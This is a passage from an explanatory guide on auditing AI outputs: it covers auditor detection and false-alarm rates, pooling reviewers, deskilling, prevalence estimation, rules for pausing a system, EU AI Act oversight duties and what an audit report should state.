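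d₁ + (1 − d₁)c

If two auditors each find 30% of faults independently, together they find 51% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). But faults that one person misses are often hard for others to find too. If the second auditor finds only 15% of what the first missed, the second audit adds 10.5 percentage points instead of 21, for a total of 40.5%.

Testers can measure c by having both auditors separately review the same outputs with planted errors. Each auditor's overall detection rate isn't enough to estimate c, because two auditors with excellent rates may miss the same errors.

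The way an organisation combines auditors' verdicts matters as much as the number of auditors. The table shows a hypothetical case with 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and two independent auditors who each catch 30% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. In the last row, a third person settles disagreements correctly 80% of the time.

| Rule for stopping an output | Faulty outputs stopped | Sound outputs stopped |
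|---|---|---|
| One auditor flags it | 6 | 49 |
| Either of two auditors flags it | 10 | 96 |
| Both auditors flag it | 2 | 2 |
| Both flag it, or a third person upholds one flag | 9 | 21 |

Requiring both auditors to agree before stopping an output reduces safety, because together they stop fewer faulty outputs than one auditor would alone. A third person can help by settling disagreements, but she has about 100 to settle.

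Auditors should work without knowing each other's verdict, as radiologists often do in double reading, because a second reader who sees "no fault found" may search less carefully. Searching together is different from reading independently, and in Wolfe's experiments it did not help pairs find rare targets. Auditors with different training may also be less likely to miss the same faults. A pharmacist will probably add more to a nurse's review of a draft about medicines than a second nurse would.

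McAleese and colleagues found that when a second contractor rated answers that a first had called flawless, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. The figure was 24% among answers where CriticGPT had pointed out a problem and the contractor could read its critique. This comparison overstates the benefit of the critiques, because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers and contractors may have believed some invented problems. Still, it is a small piece of evidence that suggests second reviewers are more useful when they check suspicious outputs than when they recheck everything.

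An organisation that can't read all its output should also consider whether the second auditor would be more useful reading different outputs. If both auditors in the first example read the same 100 outputs, they catch 51% of the faults. If they instead read 200 different outputs once, they catch 30% of the faults in twice as many outputs, which is more in total. If their misses are independent, a second reading catches more than a first reading of another output only when the output being reread is at least 1.4 times as likely to be faulty as the other one. If the second auditor finds only 15% of what the first missed, the output being reread has to be nearly three times as likely to be faulty. Second readings therefore suit outputs that are unusually risky or could do unusual harm.

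### Pooling several AI reviewers

Litvak ran a similar comparison of 11 AI reviewers, using 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they noticed different errors. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, though Litvak didn't try settings that would have made its answers more varied.

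The pool of 11 reviewers missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. If the reviewers had missed errors independently, a pool of that size with these detection rates would almost certainly have caught all 100. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and about whether the researchers had reported every measure, and none of the reviewers asked about them. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness would probably have made little difference.

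Pooling also creates work for people. The 11 reviewers made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were probably duplicates. At one minute per comment, a person would need about six hours to review the comments on each paper. An organisation that pools AI tools should merge duplicate comments and measure false alarms for the whole pool, because each tool can look precise while the combined list is too long to use.

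### Keeping the ability to audit without help

Automation bias affects decisions made while an aid is in use. Relying on the aid for months may also weaken the skills auditors need when it fails or when the work changes in a way it can't handle.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Gan and Gan describe a study in several centres that compared procedures performed without AI before and after doctors began to use AI in other procedures. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This rate is the share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, so it would also fall if fewer patients had adenomas.

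The study was observational, so the fall doesn't prove that doctors lost skill. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have put less effort into procedures without AI. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI routinely or not, then measure how well both groups work without it. The result is still a good reason for organisations to test their auditors without the aid occasionally.

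Aviation provides some supporting evidence. In simulator tests that Gan and Gan cite, pilots who relied on automation retained their physical control skills better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. Auditing depends mostly on thinking skills, though it is very different from flying.

In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker could leave people with weaker skills even if nobody is complacent. Organisations pay for practice and training to reduce missed errors. If the checker already catches nearly everything, extra human skill prevents few errors while the checker is working, so an organisation has less reason to pay for practice and training.

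In their formula for detection, extra skill helps much less when the checker is strong. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising skill from one unit to two adds about 9 percentage points to detection with the weakest checker in their illustration, but only 0.2 points with the strongest. If the checker is unavailable, the same improvement adds 14 points. An organisation that decides mainly by results on days when the checker is working will cut the practice that would help it most when the checker is unavailable.

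The illustration compares three organisations, each of which has chosen the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs. The time periods are abstract, and the organisations begin retraining as soon as the checker fails.

| Checker | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
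| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures are modelled, and they aren't a reason to choose a worse checker. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. But these averages matter less if a serious error arrives during an interruption.

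An organisation could instead set a minimum detection rate, such as catching at least half of all errors even when the checker is down. In the illustration, this minimum doesn't change the cost of the best policy with the two weaker checkers, but raises it by about 15% with the strongest.

Retraining people after the checker fails takes time, so the organisation needs some skill in reserve. Suppose auditors lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have one unit of skill left for the fourth decision, they must start with

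1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 units

If they started with exactly one unit, they would have 0.73 by then. Planning only to retrain people if the tool fails doesn't provide this reserve.

Some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who stay on active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could similarly require auditors to do a minimum amount of unaided checking, pass a regular test without the aid, and return under supervision if they fall short.

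The clinic could do this without giving patients less protection. For a random tenth of drafts, the nurse would record her verdict before seeing the aid's flags, then check the flags before the reply goes out. She would get regular practice at reviewing without the aid, and the clinic could compare what she found alone with what the aid found. The clinic would still need to plant errors to learn what they both miss.

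## Interpreting the result and deciding what to do

When the nurses finish reading, the clinic has a count of flags, which may be zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the nurses' detection rate and false-alarm rate, which the audit itself doesn't measure.

### When auditors find nothing

Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no faults. If a share p of all outputs is faulty and the auditors never miss a fault, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher, so the audit supports an upper limit of about 1% on the share of faulty outputs, at 95% confidence.

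If auditors notice only a share d of the faulty outputs they read, the chance of a clean result is (1 − pd)^300. For n outputs, the upper limit is then roughly

3 ÷ (n × d)

| Detection rate | Upper limit after 300 clean outputs | Faulty outputs this allows per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 4% | 4,000 |

A random audit that finds no faults can show that faults aren't common, but only an enormous one can show that they are very rare. If auditors detect half of the faults in the outputs they read, they would have to read about 60,000 outputs and find no faults before they could claim that no more than ten in 100,000 are faulty.

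The limit holds only if the auditors chose the outputs at random and read every one they drew. The detection rate must also come from a test on the same kinds of fault. If auditors catch 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions, the limit for omissions is about 5%, whatever the average detection rate. The system must also be unchanged since the audit, because a new model, new instructions or a new group of patients can each make an old result irrelevant.

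The detection rate is an estimate. In the earlier example of a planted-error test, it was 30%, with an interval of about 16% to 44%. After 300 clean outputs, the limit is 3.3% if the detection rate is 30%, and 6.2% if it is about 16%. A cautious organisation should publish the higher limit.

An organization that audits its AI outputs should publish every audit, not just those that found no faults. If 2% of outputs are faulty and auditors catch half of the faulty ones, a weekly audit of 300 outputs will find no faults two or three times a year by chance.

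*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero doesn't show how common faults are. That was true of its data, because the researchers had measured the share of fault patterns the checker recognised (about a fifth), not the share of individual faulty outputs it caught. If the checker had caught 20% of individual faulty outputs, 300 unflagged outputs would support an upper limit of about 5% on the fault rate, which is weak evidence but still some.

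### What a flag means

Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty, and auditors catch 50% of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 outputs, they flag 5 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 5 of the 104 flagged outputs, or 4.8%, are faulty. In general, the chance that a flagged output is faulty is

PH ÷ (PH + (1 − P)F)

where P is the prevalence, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate.

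A flag is therefore a good reason to check an output again, but not enough to conclude that it is faulty. A pass isn't conclusive either. Of the 896 outputs that the auditors passed, 5 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 1% to about 0.6%.

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching more faults does. If 1% of outputs are faulty, auditors who catch every fault but wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs will be right in 9% of their flags. Auditors who catch only half the faults but wrongly flag just 1% of sound outputs will be right in 34%.

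How often a flag is correct also depends on how the output was selected. If screening has picked out a group in which 20% of outputs are faulty, 56% of the original auditors' flags are correct. An organisation should therefore report this percentage separately for screened and randomly selected outputs.

### Estimating prevalence from flags

Flagged outputs include detected faults and false alarms, so the flag rate R is

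R = PH + (1 − P)F

Solving for the prevalence gives

P = (R − F) ÷ (H − F)

If auditors flag 12% of a random sample, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimated share of outputs that are actually bad is (12 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 5%. The raw 12% is more than double that estimate.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI models that judge other models' answers. Recent examples mostly concern automated judges, but the arithmetic is the same for human judges.

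Sometimes the correction changes the estimate very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others, so the corrected estimate is 26.5%. False alarms added about 4.3 percentage points and misses removed about 4.6, but an auditor has to measure both rates to know that the errors nearly cancel out.

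The correction becomes unreliable when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable in this case and its interval can widen sharply. The table shows this for a random sample of 1,000 outputs, 5% of them faulty, and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | Outputs flagged | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
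|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 5% | 2% to 8% |
| 50% | 12% | 5% | 0% to 10% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 5% | 0% to 24% |

These intervals are too narrow because they treat the detection and false-alarm rates as exactly known. In the middle row, a false-alarm rate of 8% instead of 10% would nearly double the estimate, to 9.5%, and a rate of 12% would reduce it to zero. Testers who measure a 10% rate on 120 sound items have a margin of error of about five points. They would need about 3,500 sound items to reduce that to one point.

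In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions in a test of AI models. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 once all the uncertainty was included. According to the paper, such a result can't support a headline claim.

The formula can also produce impossible estimates. If auditors with a 10% false-alarm rate flag only 8% of outputs, the estimated prevalence is −5%, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) rightly calls meaningless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is sensible as long as the organisation also reports an upper limit, because an estimate of zero doesn't mean every output is sound.

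Rechecking the flagged outputs is often a better solution. Suppose auditors flag 120 of 1,000 outputs, and a pharmacist with the full records confirms 25 of them. If she is always right, no false alarms remain, and the estimated error rate is 2.5% divided by the detection rate of 50%, which is again 5%. But the interval is about 3% to 7% instead of 0% to 10%, again assuming the detection rate is known. This takes 120 rechecks, which a clinic would want to do anyway before acting on the flags.

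Both methods assume that the auditors' rates were the same in the audit as in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges this assumption for its automated classifier. The assumption is harder to defend for people, who may flag outputs less readily when faults are rare.

### After a finding

If a nurse flags the ibuprofen draft, the clinic holds it while a pharmacist confirms the fault against the patient's record. The clinic can mix the flagged draft with a few unflagged ones, without telling the pharmacist which is which, so that she doesn't simply agree with the nurse.

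If the pharmacist confirms the fault, the clinic should look for the same fault in outputs that nobody has read. Because the clinic now knows what to look for, a targeted search is faster than random sampling. Staff can search for every reply that mentions ibuprofen or a similar drug, by generic or brand name, and was meant for a patient whose record lists a blood thinner. They should start with replies that have already been sent, since the patients who received them may be taking the pills.

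To find the cause, staff could next give the system the same message again with the medicines list pasted in. If the new draft contains a warning, the list probably wasn't reaching the system before. Warnings about other drug interactions could then be missing too, so staff would have to check many more replies. If the system still gives no warning, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in how it weighs the information.

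The clinic should also read a larger random sample, because the same cause may produce faults that nobody thought to search for. One confirmed fault in 300 random outputs, with a detection rate of 50%, gives a best estimate of about 0.7% for the fault rate and raises the upper limit from 2% to about 3.1%. If the nurses read another 600 outputs and find no more faults, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

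Whether to pause the system depends on how much harm it could do during the search. A pause can cover only some of the system's tasks. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to read head scans. A radiologist who finds an error corrects that patient's report, while the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. The clinic could stop using AI for replies about medicines and keep using it for appointments. After a repair, the clinic needs a new random sample, because the old one was taken before the system changed.

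The nurse can do only some of this herself. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. An auditor who can correct drafts but cannot reach the people responsible for the system may correct the same fault every week.

### Setting a threshold for action

Auditors have to decide how suspicious an output must look before they flag it. The auditors who catch 50% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate have a d′ of about 1.28. With the same ability, they could set a stricter or more lenient threshold. The table shows the results of different thresholds for 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty.

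| Standard for flagging | False-alarm rate | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when fairly sure | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| When suspicious | 10% | 5 | 99 |
| On slight doubt | 30% | 8 | 297 |

Moving from the top row to the middle adds about 28 false alarms for each extra fault caught, and moving from the middle to the bottom adds about 72. If a recheck takes ten minutes, that is nearly 5 hours of work per extra fault in the first case and 12 hours in the second. Flagging on slight doubt is therefore wasteful for spelling mistakes but easily worthwhile for dangerous doses, so auditors may need different standards for different faults.

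An organisation faces a similar choice about when to pause a system. Suppose its auditors read 300 random outputs and catch half the faults, and it would tolerate faults in 0.2% of outputs but not in 2%.

| Rule | Chance of pausing if 2% are faulty | Chance of pausing if 0.2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause after one confirmed fault | 95% | 26% |
| Pause after two confirmed faults | 80% | 4% |

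Neither rule is right for every system. Pausing after one fault makes sense if an unnecessary pause would waste an afternoon, while waiting for two may be better if a pause would close a service that patients need. If a fault could kill someone, one confirmed case is enough to stop at least the affected use. The organisation should choose its rule before the audit, because people who have just found one fault, and would have to bear the consequences of a pause, may persuade themselves that the fault was a fluke.

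None of these rules protects against an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a patient's file. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats anticipatory oversight, which happens before an agent acts, as a complement to reactive oversight, which happens afterwards. It adds that if reactive oversight alone isn't effective enough, the European Union's requirement for effective oversight would oblige an agent's provider to design for earlier checks.

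Auditors who review an AI's actions in advance can still miss errors. If they catch half of all wrong deletions, the other half go ahead, so an organisation should make such actions reversible where it can. A system that moves files to an archive for 30 days before deleting them gives auditors a second chance to catch mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Article 14 governs the design of high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

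- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. Either of them can therefore prevent the action, which gives more protection than requiring only one confirmation. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

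The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties under the AI Act. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. An audit finding could easily be such a reason. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

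Deployers must normally keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. These logs can help find earlier cases of a fault, but only if they contain enough to reconstruct the outputs.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some hiring systems, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices. The duties mostly don't cover systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

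The amendment also softened a general duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

Neither article requires a detection rate. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they are competent to cover periods when an automated component is down. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present, and argues that regulators are poorly placed to verify that ability. A planted-error test would give regulators results to examine. Without one, deployers may offer much weaker evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence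 gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the dates moved, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it may appear, because it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and people can be aware of it and still defer to the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the duty will be to enforce. A deployer that gives its staff 30 seconds per case can cause over-reliance even if the provider's warnings are good.

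### Whether oversight duties make systems safer

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two connected flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because governments can point to the human check without fixing the underlying problems.

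An audit can lower the risk in each reply and still increase the number of faulty replies that reach patients, if it leads a clinic to use its AI system more. Suppose that without auditors, a clinic would trust the system with only 1,000 simple replies a week. If 2% were faulty, 20 faulty replies would reach patients. After the clinic appoints auditors who catch half the faults, its managers feel safe enough to use the system for 5,000 replies a week. At the same fault rate, 100 of those are faulty, and 50 reach patients.

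Spatola (2026) questions the assumption that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Spatola describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, objects in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI.

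Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They think organisations can fix this by deciding who monitors what, with what information and with what authority to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an earlier account that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a nurse may lack self-control in this sense when tired, or fitting intentions if their bonus depends on speed.

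Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down each person's role exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore reveal weaknesses in a plan, but showing that the resulting oversight prevents harm would require measuring what overseers catch.

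Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show that evidence supports the oversight they propose, and obtain public approval before they adopt it. A good planted-error test could supply part of that evidence, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They disagree about what should happen without such evidence, and Green has the better argument. Physicians in Biro's study corrected only about a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies, so an organisation shouldn't assume that review by qualified people makes a system safe. An organisation that hasn't tested its auditors should assume the audit catches very little when it decides whether to use the system.

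### What an audit report must state

*From Process to Evidence* argues that people can't rely appropriately on an AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. It found that New York's court rules and guidance offer training, checklists and review duties in place of that evidence. An audit report can easily do the same, by describing a careful procedure and leaving out the numbers. For a reader to judge the result, the report must state:

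- the system and its version, the dates of the audit, and any changes since
- the purpose of the audit, and whether auditors read outputs before or after release
- how many outputs the system produced, how many the auditors read, and how the organisation chose them
- what counted as a fault, in the words the auditors received, and how the report grades severity
- who the auditors were, whom they answered to, and whether they could stop an output
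- how long they spent on each output, and which records and AI tools they had
- their detection rate for each important type of fault, with the number of planted errors, the date of the test and the margin of error
- their false-alarm rate, with the number of sound items behind it
- how many outputs they flagged, how many flags someone confirmed, and how
- the estimated prevalence with its interval, or the upper limit if they found nothing, and the calculation behind it
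- which kinds of fault the audit could not have found
- what the organisation did about each serious finding, including its search of unread outputs, the cause if known, and anything still unresolved
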